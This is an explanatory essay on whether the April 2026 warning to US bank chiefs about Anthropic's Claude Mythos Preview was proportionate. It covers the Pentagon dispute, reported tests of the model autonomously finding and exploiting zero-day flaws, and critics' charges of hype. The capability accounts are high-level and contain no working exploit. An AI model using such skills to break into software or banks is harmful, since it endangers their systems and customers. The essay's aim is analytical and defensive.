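# The dispute over whether the Claude Mythos banking alarm was proportionate

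## The events of February to April 2026 that the dispute is about

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, or Mythos, an artificial intelligence model. Anthropic said it would not offer the model to the public because it was so skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, the company gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their own systems first. On the same day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of some of the largest American banks to warn them about Mythos. By the end of that week, the Bank of Canada had held a similar meeting and the Bank of England was preparing one.

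Central bankers and many security specialists thought the alarm was justified. Some commentators saw hype or politics in it. The question of politics arises because the administration that warned banks about Anthropic's model had spent the previous five weeks trying to get rid of Anthropic's products.

### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic's main product is Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can analyse documents, write computer code and carry out tasks with some independence. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 26 March, gives the fullest dated account of how Claude became a political matter. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since November 2024. In July 2025 the Defense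 Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for these customers already ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin found no sign that the department had objected to these terms or regarded the company as a security risk.

Anthropic and the Pentagon began to disagree in the autumn of 2025, in talks about putting Claude on a new military platform. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed, except for the two uses that its terms already excluded. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to drop the two exclusions,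 or the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk. Hegseth also suggested that the government might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei publicly refused two days later. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) defended the two exceptions on different grounds. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, because the government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble those records into a picture of anyone's life. His main argument against fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved, was that today's models are too unreliable, and he allowed that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each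 other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was a necessity.

Pentagon officials held that the military must be free to use a technology for every lawful purpose, and that a supplier who restricts lawful use is putting itself into the chain of command, O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*. Even hostile critics such as Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, accepted that a vendor that can restrict uses during operations gives the military a single point of failure. The manner of the refusal also angered defence officials, who believed that Amodei had written for an audience of AI engineers, at Anthropic and at its rivals, and might turn them against military work, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion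 at risk*.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month grace period for departments, like the Pentagon, that already depended on it. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Axios noted that, taken literally, this ban would have stopped Nvidia from selling Anthropic the chips it runs on. A month later the government's lawyer told Lin that the ban on commercial dealings had "absolutely no legal effect at all".

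The designation had legal effect. It bars a company from supplying certain sensitive military systems because an adversary might use the company's products to sabotage them. Congress wrote the underlying laws with foreign adversaries in mind, and the Pentagon had never before applied the label to an American company, as Quartz noted. As Lin described it, the Pentagon's file was about whether it could trust Anthropic as a supplier. The Pentagon's reasons were that Anthropic might tamper with Claude, had insisted on its restrictions, and had been hostile in the press. None of the reasons she quoted concerned hacking ability.

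The Treasury acted quickly. On 2 March Bessent announced that his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products (Salcedo, 2026, *Anthropic Loses All US Treasury Contracts, Bessent Says*). His statement, quoted in Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026), echoed the Pentagon's complaint: "no private company will ever dictate the terms of our national security". The State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services also complied with Trump's directive. Bessent had therefore publicly dropped Anthropic 36 days before he called in the bankers on 7 April.

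Anthropic received formal notice of the designation on 4 March, in two letters from Hegseth dated 3 March, each citing a different law. Amodei (2026) replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation applied only to work done directly under Pentagon contracts and left the vast majority of customers unaffected. He also said Anthropic would go to court, which it did on 9 March.

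Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March. She found it likely that the government had punished the company for airing the dispute in the press, which the First Amendment forbids. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's directive and the designation under one of the two laws, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude in the ordinary way. Lin suspended the order for seven days to allow an appeal, and the Justice Department gave notice of one on 2 April, according to Bloomberg's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026). On 8 April, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), three D.C. Circuit appeals judges refused to pause the designation under the other law but agreed to hear the case quickly.

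Two courts could rule differently because Hegseth had used two laws, and challenges under one of them go straight to the appeals court in Washington, as Parloff (2026) explained in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. The judges also decided on different grounds. Lin concluded that the government had probably broken the law, while the Washington panel left that question open and weighed the company's financial losses against the harm to a military that had to keep an unwanted supplier in the middle of a war.

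Kilpatrick's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* (2026) explained the practical result to the law firm's clients. The 17 agencies in Lin's order could keep using Claude, and so could military contractors in their other business, but Claude remained barred from Pentagon work on the sensitive systems. The litigation continued well past April, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record for its actions "slim".

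### The leak of 26 March

The public learned that Mythos existed on the day of Lin's ruling. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly searchable, including a draft blog post announcing the model. Anthropic blamed human error in configuring the system that publishes its website. Security professionals similarly explained that the system makes uploaded files public unless someone changes the setting.

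The draft described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". It predicted a wave of models that would exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond, and it set out a plan to give defenders the model first. Anthropic confirmed less. Its spokesperson called the model "a step change", named cybersecurity as one of its strengths, and said the company was being deliberate about the release. The files also described an invitation-only retreat for the heads of European companies, at a country manor in England, where guests would try unreleased Claude capabilities.

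The leak shows that Anthropic had written its warning about hackers and its plan for a restricted release at least twelve days before Bessent and Powell met the banks. Officials therefore did not originate those two parts of the alarm, whatever they contributed to it later.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

Four computer security terms recur throughout the dispute. To explain them, suppose a bank's website has a page where customers download old statements. The page should check that a statement belongs to the customer asking for it, but a programmer forgot to include the check on one rarely used form.

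That omission is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method of using it, in this case a dependable way to pull up strangers' statements. Building an exploit is a separate job from finding the vulnerability, and many vulnerabilities never yield a usable one. As long as the company that wrote the website software does not know about the flaw, it is a zero-day and has no fix. Once the company learns of it and issues a corrected version, the bank still has to install that version, which is called patching.

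An attacker who finds the omission first can read statements until the bank patches it, but the bank or its supplier may prevent any attack by finding it first. A tool that finds such omissions quickly therefore helps whichever side gets to use it first, which is the reason Anthropic gave for restricting Mythos. Even after a fix is published, banks remain exposed until they install it, and attackers can learn from the fix where the flaw was.

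### What Anthropic announced on 7 April

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) presented the model together with a programme of the same name for using it in defence. The programme gave Mythos to eleven named partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. (Press reports at the time often said "about 40"; Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) later put the initial number at roughly 50.) JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. After the free credits, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) fed into the model and $125 per million it produced.

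Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos generally available, but it intended to sell models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It also disclosed that it had been discussing Mythos's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with US officials.

The central claim was that Mythos could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them without human steering. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

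*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical post of the same day, compared Mythos with earlier models. In one test, the researchers gave models a set of flaws in the Firefox browser and asked for working exploits. Mythos succeeded 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6, until then Anthropic's best model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Firefox's makers had already fixed those flaws in the next version, so the test measured skill at building exploits, not at finding vulnerabilities. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos took full control of ten fully patched programs. No earlier Anthropic model had done this even once.

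Anthropic also said that some of its engineers, who had no formal security training, had asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. It said it had not trained the model specifically for hacking. The skill had come with general improvement in coding and reasoning, so other companies' models could be expected to acquire it too. Carlini and colleagues thought defenders would gain most in the long run, but that attackers might have the advantage for a while.

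Outsiders could check very little of this on 7 April. Software makers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, and Anthropic withheld the details of the rest to avoid helping attackers. The researchers conceded that this made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic fingerprints of several unpublished findings, which would let anyone confirm later that Anthropic had held those documents in April. The figure of "thousands" of severe flaws was partly an extrapolation from 198 of the model's reports that outside contractors had reviewed by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of those reports.

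The technical post was also more measured than the announcement. It rated the FFmpeg flaw, one of the announcement's three main examples, as less than critical and probably hard to exploit. It also reported that Mythos had found a flaw in a program that isolates a cloud service's customers from one another, but had failed to turn it into a working exploit.

Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's examples did not specifically concern financial institutions. The closest was a browser flaw through which a hacker's website could read data from another site the victim had open, such as, in Anthropic's example, the victim's bank. That would endanger the bank's customers, but it falls well short of a danger to the banking system.

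### The April meeting

Bessent and Powell met the bankers at the Treasury's headquarters in Washington on Tuesday 7 April. Bloomberg made the meeting public later that week. The officials had summoned Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs, among others. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend. JPMorgan was the only bank that Anthropic had named as a Glasswing partner, so the bankers at the meeting were hearing about a model that a competitor already had. Regulators class all of these banks as systemically important, meaning that if any one of them failed or stopped operating, it could damage the whole financial system.

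Bessent and Powell's stated purpose was to make sure that the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Neither Bloomberg nor Reuters reported any order to the banks or any claim that an attack was under way.

Nearly everything known about the meeting came from anonymous sources. The Fed and the banks declined to comment, and the Treasury did not respond. Reuters' own sources, whose account appears in RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*, confirmed the date, place, purpose and Dimon's absence. Reuters relied on Bloomberg for the other names, and the two agencies may have spoken to some of the same people. The meeting itself is not in doubt, because Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, answered a question about it on Fox News that Friday and spoke of "a sense of urgency".

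Hassett also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until officials had "figured everything out", which makes the restriction sound like an arrangement with the government. But the leaked draft shows that Anthropic was planning a restricted release by late March, though officials may well have had a say in how long the restriction would last.

It is harder to tell how urgent the meeting was. Bloomberg described it as called at short notice, but many of the executives were already in Washington for the Financial Services Forum, a lobby group of the biggest lenders. One of Reuters' sources said the invitations went out while most of them were there. Bessent and Powell therefore did not have to pull five chief executives away from New York and Charlotte, and the meeting was less disruptive than the word "summoned" suggests. Still, the officials may have considered the matter urgent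 and taken advantage of the executives being in town.

Another source told Reuters that Anthropic had briefed senior government officials and people in the industry before the release, so the two officials were not reacting to that day's headlines. It is less clear what in those briefings worried Bessent. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reported in June that part of what worried him was a possible outage in the networks that carry money between banks, which would leave banks unable to send payments.

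Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a signal that the worry was about the financial system and had nothing to do with the administration's fight with Anthropic. The inference is reasonable, since the Fed supervises banks and had no part in the Pentagon's contracts. But the sources were unnamed and were inferring other people's motives, and their reasoning applies more to Powell than to Bessent.

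### Four questions in the word "proportionate"

The word "proportionate" covers at least four different questions. A security researcher who thinks Anthropic oversold Mythos and a central banker who thinks the authorities should at least have held a meeting are answering different ones, so their views don't contradict each other.

One question is how capable the model was. This is a technical matter that tests can do much to settle, by measuring how many flaws Mythos finds, how many it can turn into exploits, and how far it is ahead of older models and human experts. In April almost all the evidence came from Anthropic.

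The danger to banks depended on their own defences as well as on that capability. Banks use the operating systems and browsers in which Mythos had found flaws, which is a reason for concern. But they also have layers of defence behind that software, and Anthropic's announcement did not show the model getting through a bank's defences. A person can therefore believe every number in the announcement and still doubt that a payment system was at risk. However, even a model only slightly better than its predecessors could do serious harm to a bank that is slow to patch its software.

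Whether the response fitted the danger depends on how likely an attack was and on how much effort and disruption the response involved. A private warning to executives who are already in town involves little of either, so a small chance that payments would stop might be enough to justify it. New rules, or public statements that could frighten depositors, would need stronger evidence. Officials had to decide in early April with what they knew then, so their decision could have been reasonable even if later findings show it was wrong.

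The last question is whether other motives shaped the alarm. Anthropic had a product to sell and a reputation to defend in court. The administration had a quarrel with the company and possibly a reason to look for a way out of it. The Russian outlet Pandora focused mostly on these motives and read the banking alarm as a continuation of the Pentagon affair. Evidence about motive is a reason to check a warning more carefully, but it cannot show that the warning was false, because a company can profit from a real danger and an official with a political interest in raising an alarm may be right to raise it.

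## The Russian outlet Pandora's case that politics and hype shaped the alarm

Pandora (in full Ящик Пандоры, "Pandora's Box") published *Anthropic Mythos* on 10 April 2026, as news of the April meeting was spreading around the world. In the headline, the outlet asked whether the model was a threat to the financial system or a master class in narrative management, which means shaping how the public understands an event. The article concludes that it was a bit of both, describing a real technical threat, a political quarrel inseparable from it, and a layer of hype that is "managed but not invented".

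Pandora took the threat seriously. It wrote that the industry had received a warning it could not ignore, approved of Anthropic's restricted release, and ended by saying that this was not the end of the world, "yet". It disagreed with the central bankers about how much of the alarm came from the model and how much from the people talking about it.

### What kind of site Pandora is

Pandora, which is not a news agency, describes itself on pages such as *Эти люди со странными фамилиями* (Ящик Пандоры, 2026) as an information site about science, history, religion, education, culture and politics. It also jokes there about a legend that it once published "secret knowledge".

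Much of the text on the site comes from machines. Ящик Пандоры's *Засилье роботов на сайте до степени абсурда* (2026) includes a January complaint from a reader that robots were taking the site over. The administrator, known as Brahman, replied that a bot automatically writes the "editors' comments" on all articles and that he had not built a way to switch it off. A June page, Ящик Пандоры's *Ольга Ускова про Палантир, отъезд специалистов и запреты Телеграма и Роблокса* (2026), carries a comment that opens with the same kind of summary points and is labelled as AI-produced. A bot very probably also wrote the editors' comment on the Mythos article, so it does not count as a second opinion.

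It is unclear who wrote the article, or whether a person did. The article cites no interviews by Pandora, only sixteen links, nearly all to American news outlets and Anthropic's posts, so its argument is at least easy to check. An American security expert called Project Glasswing "a big deal", which Pandora translated as a large business transaction, a small error that suggests hasty or automatic translation.

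### The technical threat, which Pandora accepted

Pandora began with what Mythos could do and found it frightening. Its list includes the old flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, and a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. The FreeBSD flaw let anyone on the internet take full control of a machine, and Mythos found and exploited it without human help after the first request. Mythos also wrote a browser exploit that combined four vulnerabilities to get past the protections of both the browser and the operating system.

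If anything, Pandora was too trusting of Anthropic's claims. Its article says, and repeats in the conclusion, that a number of industry experts had independently confirmed the company's technical data, but on 10 April outsiders could still check very little of it. Experts had called the claims credible and worrying, which is not the same as reproducing the results. The article includes a warning from Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, against taking the claims on trust without figures for false alarms and a clear account of how people had checked the model's findings. The author agreed that nobody could call the numbers fully verified without such data, but still described the leap in capability as confirmed.

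Pandora also reported that Mythos reproduced vulnerabilities and built a demonstration exploit at the first attempt in 83.1% of cases, but it did not name the test. Reproducing a flaw that somebody has already described is a narrower skill than discovering one, and neither is the same as breaking into a bank. A reader could easily mistake the figure for a success rate against real targets.

These mistakes all make the threat look better established than it was, so they count against dismissing Pandora as a site bent on playing the danger down. They also mean that the article adds no evidence on the technical question. Its distinctive part is the argument that politics and hype shaped the alarm.

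### The date of the meeting and the empty chair

Pandora called Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon an inescapable background. Its summary of the fight is mostly accurate, including the odd result that Anthropic had lost its Pentagon contracts but could still work with civilian agencies. Pandora also called the legal situation contradictory, and it remained so. In August a court found that the Pentagon had retaliated for public criticism (BFM.ru, *Суд США встал на сторону Anthropic в конфликте ИИ-компании с Пентагоном*). In September the Pentagon won a two-to-one ruling (Antipov, 2026, *Пентагон победил Anthropic в суде из-за ограничений на автономное оружие*).

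The author wrote that, against this background, the emergency summons to the bankers looked "at the very least ambiguous". Neither of the two observations behind this suspicion holds up.

The first is the timing. Bessent and Powell gathered the bankers on Tuesday 7 April, according to Bloomberg, the first source on Pandora's own list, and a memo from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation the next day, 8 April, so the meeting cannot have been a response to the ruling. Pandora's chronology puts the meeting "on the same day" as the ruling, which makes the two look like parts of one campaign. Mythos launched on the day of the meeting, and Bessent and Powell said they wanted to talk about it.

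Pandora also noted that JPMorgan, a partner in Project Glasswing, missed the meeting because Jamie Dimon was absent, while officials summoned the other large banks, which had no such tie to Anthropic. The article doesn't explain what this shows, but it seems to imply that officials deliberately summoned only banks without ties to Anthropic.

The officials did invite JPMorgan's Dimon. FStech's *US treasury secretary Bessent met with top bankers over Anthropic cyber risks* lists him among those invited, and Fox News, citing Bloomberg, reports that he was summoned but could not attend. *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (Azhar, 2026), a Reuters report, cites a source who confirmed that he was unable to attend. None of the three reports gives the reason. Even if the officials had left JPMorgan out, the reason could have been that it was the only large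 bank that already had the model and so had little need to be told about it.

Without these two points, Pandora's political argument rests only on the fact that the administration was fighting Anthropic in court while it warned banks about the company's model. That fact is notable, but it is weak evidence of why the officials acted.

### What Pandora took from Platformer

For the charge of hype, Pandora relied on Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, a column in an American technology newsletter. According to Pandora, Platformer "wrote directly" that AI companies increasingly draw criticism for gloomy prophecies about their own products, which look like a strange new form of marketing. The author then explained how such marketing would work. The more frightening a company's model sounds, the more impressive the company's restraint appears. (Whether Anthropic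 did profit in this way is a larger question, on which other critics had more to say than Pandora.)

The column contains a milder version of the sentence. The columnist wrote that critics had "often" objected to such pronouncements, which "can come across" as marketing hype. He gave this as one reason for doing some checking. The other was that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which he had already disclosed at the top of the column. He then asked security experts what they made of Mythos and put the result in his headline.

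His main source was Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook and Yahoo, who considered Glasswing really necessary. Stamos expected that in about six months, openly downloadable models would match the leading companies' models at finding bugs, and every ransomware gang could then find and use flaws at little cost. Pandora also quoted this forecast, but changed it to "open Chinese models" catching up with Mythos, though Stamos mentioned neither China nor Mythos in that sentence. Stamos was also unsure how long the danger would last. The supply of flaws that such models can find might be huge but finite, so that defenders can work through it, or every new model might expose kinds of flaw that nobody has imagined.

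Pandora gives little sign that the column was on the whole alarmed. Its list of sources calls the column an "independent assessment" of Anthropic's claims, which is wrong. The columnist had a personal tie to the company through his fiancé, which Pandora does not mention. Most of the other experts he drew on worked for Glasswing participants, such as Cisco's chief security officer, whose statement came out with Anthropic's announcement. Stamos was the only outsider he quoted on how serious the threat was, and he did not say that he had tested the model. The column is therefore weak evidence that the danger was real, and it does not support the claim that the danger was marketing.

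It also cannot be evidence about the banking alarm, because the columnist was writing on 7 April, two days before Bloomberg revealed the meeting, and did not discuss banks. His objections differed from Pandora's. He was uneasy that a company proposed to protect the public from dangerous models by building them first, and that a private company now had the means to break into much of the world's software.

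### Whether Anthropic ever meant to release Mythos

Pandora's most specific claim about hype is that Anthropic had always planned a controlled launch of Mythos, not an open release, and that an accidental leak turned it into an apocalyptic story. If so, Anthropic would deserve little credit for not releasing the model openly.

Anthropic's own documents differ from this account. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the long safety report released with the model, dates the first version for wide internal use to 24 February. In testing, staff then found that it could discover and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers without help. "Based on these findings", Anthropic decided to give the model to a small group of partners, though a footnote adds that the company's safety policy had not required this. Since the decision followed testing, Anthropic had presumably left the matter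 open until then.

The leaked drafts from March support the same conclusion. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), they said Anthropic would begin with a small group of customers and gradually widen access through the service that lets other companies' software use its models. The model was very expensive to run, and the drafts mention work to make it much more efficient "before any general release". So in March Anthropic was thinking about a general release at some point, and it was going slowly partly because of cost, not only because of danger. Cost gives sceptics a better argument than the one Pandora made.

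By 7 April Anthropic had no plan to release this particular model, as Pandora said, but Pandora was wrong to claim that it had "never" had one. Anthropic did show restraint, though for the class as a whole this lasted about two months, until it released a model of the same class to the general public on 9 June, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Pandora probably also made too much of the leak, which came from a misconfigured website. The leak brought the news forward by twelve days, and Pandora noted that shares in cybersecurity companies fell. But Anthropic wrote the frightening language itself and used more of it in its planned announcement, which warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". The announcement would have been a better starting point than the leak for an argument about narrative management.

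Kevin Hassett gave a third version on Fox News, saying that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until officials were ready. He listed this among the steps the administration was taking to keep everybody safe. In the system card, Anthropic attributed the decision to its test results and mentioned no agreement with the government. Hassett may have known of an unpublished understanding, or he may have been claiming some credit for a restriction that Anthropic had already announced.

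Pandora did not use his remark, though it is about the best example of narrative management in the episode. The remark fits Pandora's general point that everyone involved, including regulators, took up the story of a uniquely dangerous model, but it fits the suspicion of a vendetta much less well, because Hassett was presenting Anthropic as cooperative two days after the government had beaten it in court.

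### The reply from Bloomberg's sources

The most direct answer to Pandora's suspicion came from some of Bloomberg's sources, who said Powell's presence pointed to systemic risk and not to the quarrel with Anthropic. Pandora cited Bloomberg's story but left this remark out. Bloomberg had published it by the morning of 10 April, Washington time, before most people had formed the suspicion. It did not list the remark among that morning's additions, so the remark was probably in the story from the start.

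The remark's value depends on what an unnamed source could have known. People who attended a meeting or helped arrange it can say when it took place, who came and what the officials told them. Other reporters can check those facts, and in this case they did. Reuters found its own sources, and a person who knew Brian Moynihan's schedule confirmed to Fox News that the Bank of America chief had attended.

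A banker in the room heard what Bessent said but could not observe why he had called the meeting. An official at the Treasury or the Fed might know why, but would also have an interest in making the reason sound respectable to the public. Bloomberg attributed the view to only "some" of its sources and did not say whether they were bankers or officials. They were interpreting Powell's presence, and readers can judge that interpretation without knowing their names.

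This interpretation is fairly good, since the Fed sets its policy independently of the White House and Powell had little to gain from involving himself in the Pentagon's quarrel. His attendance makes it unlikely that the meeting was only political. But Powell may have come because of the banks while Bessent also had other reasons.

Mueller's June report on Bessent's worry about payment networks is better evidence about Bessent. Mueller's sources, also unnamed, said financial institutions had warned of the danger, and that banks had been working with the Treasury and the Fed for years on other ways to move money in an outage. That worry is much older than the fight over military contracts, and it gives Bessent an ordinary reason to call the bankers in.

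### Three different claims about politics

Like Pandora, Fox News covered the meeting alongside the court case the same week. Its story opened by describing cybersecurity threats "posed by AI giant Anthropic", which made the company sound like the attacker. When its reporters asked the Pentagon about the meeting, the Pentagon referred them to a statement that had nothing to do with banks. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, had posted it on the day of the appeals court's ruling, celebrating the ruling as "a resounding victory for military readiness".

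Other commentators saw no politics in the meeting. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #2*, thought Bessent and Powell had summoned the wrong executives but called the meeting a start. Pandora's reading was not the standard one in Russia either. The business daily Kommersant, in *Mythos развенчал банковскую защиту*, treated the regulators' fears as technical and quoted a security specialist, Mona Arkhipova, who expected the world's financial system to collapse if criminals got such a tool. She complained that sanctions would keep Mythos from Russian banks that needed it for their defence.

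People who bring up politics in this affair may mean at least three things, and Pandora's author slides between them.

Pandora hints that politics caused the meeting, and that without the Pentagon quarrel Bessent would not have called the bankers in. The evidence for this is poor. The date and the guest list count against it, and so does what the officials said. They told banks to protect themselves from Mythos and similar models, and no report says they told anyone to drop Anthropic as a supplier. Announcing that a company's product is powerful enough to worry the Federal Reserve would also be a strange way to punish the company. The main evidence for a political motive is Bessent's public break with Anthropic in March, which shows hostility but doesn't connect that hostility to the meeting.

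The more modest claim that politics coloured how people read the meeting is plainly true. Fox's opening, the Pentagon's answer and Pandora's own article are all examples. Pandora went further and wrote that it was practically impossible, in public, to tell honest concern from pressure on dissenters. But anyone can do much of that sorting by checking the dates and who was invited.

The critics' remaining claim, that agencies of one government contradicted each other, is well supported and doesn't require guessing at anyone's motives. The contradiction was more practical than logical. The Pentagon said it could not trust Anthropic as a supplier, the Treasury and the Fed said Anthropic's model could endanger banks, and both could be right. But a government that believed the model could endanger banks needed Anthropic's help, and this one had spent the spring trying to cut its ties with the company.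 The Observer's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI heralds a new era of cybersecurity* (2026) discussed the same contradiction later in April, after news that the National Security Agency was already using the model even though the administration had called Anthropic an "unacceptable" security risk. Platformer's columnist had noticed the problem on the first day. Anthropic told him it had offered to help the government evaluate Mythos, and he could not tell whether anyone in Washington was accepting the offer.

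## The charge that Anthropic exaggerated the danger for commercial gain

Pandora borrowed its marketing argument from an American debate that began within a day of Anthropic's announcement. Some well-known researchers in AI and computer security thought Anthropic had made Mythos sound more dangerous than it was, and several people, some of them Anthropic's competitors, added that it had done so to make money or win influence. Tests can show whether Anthropic exaggerated, but its motives are much harder to establish, and most of the technical critics said little about them.

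### Marcus's three reasons

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of large language models, made the technical case against the alarm on 8 April in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He was responding to a New York Times column in which Thomas Friedman worried about children accidentally blowing up the power grid.

Marcus objected that Anthropic had made the model's job easier by switching off "sandboxing". A browser runs each web page's code in a sandbox, a sealed-off process that can't reach the rest of the computer, so an attacker has to break the browser's code and then break out of the sandbox. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, traced the objection to Philo Groves, a security researcher writing about the Firefox test. In that test, Mythos built working exploits 181 times and Claude Opus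 4.6 did so twice. Groves added that Mythos had built on flaws the older model had already found.

The objection is fair about the 181 exploits, since none of them alone would have given an attacker control of an ordinary Firefox user's computer. It weakens the comparison between the two models less, because Opus 4.6 took the same test. It also doesn't apply to Anthropic's four-vulnerability browser exploit, which got past such protections, though outsiders couldn't verify that exploit in April.

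Marcus also argued that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could already do "a fair amount" of what Mythos did, though he added that the set-up was simplified. The evidence was a test of small models by AISLE, an AI security company. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the models succeeded when someone told them which code to examine and what kind of flaw to look for.

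Much of the scepticism goes back to this one test, though someone following the debate in mid-April could easily have counted five independent findings. The chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, publicised the result, and Marcus cited him. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion" in reply to AISLE's own post, according to TelecomLive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. The security expert Bruce Schneier also relied on the test. Newport then listed the Hugging Face executive, AISLE's Stanislav Fort and Schneier as if they were separate confirmations, and a reader pointed out under the column that the executive had only been quoting Fort's experiment.

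LeCun's remark about self-delusion also implies that Anthropic believed its own warning. That is close to the opposite of the cynical sales tactic people took him to be alleging.

Marcus's remaining reason was that Mythos was only incrementally better than recent models, whereas Anthropic had written of "a striking leap" in its scores. Both descriptions fit some of the numbers. Newport pointed to a standard cybersecurity test on which Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, and called this solid incremental progress. He also noted that Anthropic had credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 zero-days, so the "thousands" it now claimed for Mythos were an increase in something its models could already do. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Scientific American that a large fraction of his colleagues also saw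 "pretty much more of the same" (*What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*).

But going from two exploits to 181 doesn't look like steady progress. One possible explanation is that an exploit takes many steps in a row and fails if any step fails. Suppose, for illustration, that an exploit needs 20 steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about 1% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 36%. Steady progress on single steps can therefore look like a sudden jump in finished attacks, which are what a bank would care about. So Marcus could be right about the trend but wrong to find it reassuring.

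Marcus wrote that "to a certain degree" he felt "we were played", but in the same paragraph he called the demonstration proof that the country needed to get its regulation and technical defences in order. In an earlier post, *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he had credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint" and passed on a friend's view that outsiders could not separate real concern from fear used as marketing. He wanted government oversight of what companies release. His disagreement with the alarm was mostly about how soon the danger would arrive.

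### What Khlaaf found missing

Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, told a journalist that Anthropic had given no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing automated security tools. She added that withholding the model, even from independent evaluators, served Anthropic's "safety first" image while preventing experts from checking its claims. Her employer, the AI Now Institute, reposted the remarks. Henry Ajder, another specialist quoted in the same article, disagreed. He thought the claims looked substantial and did not see "security theatre".

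A false positive is a report of a flaw that isn't there. The false positive rate matters because there is far more sound code than flawed code. In a program with 10,000 sections, ten of which contain a vulnerability, a tool that finds all ten but also wrongly flags 2% of the sound sections will produce about 210 reports, and only one in 21 will be correct. The tool's maker could truthfully announce that it had found every vulnerability, but anyone using it, for attack or defence, would still need skilled people to sort through the reports.

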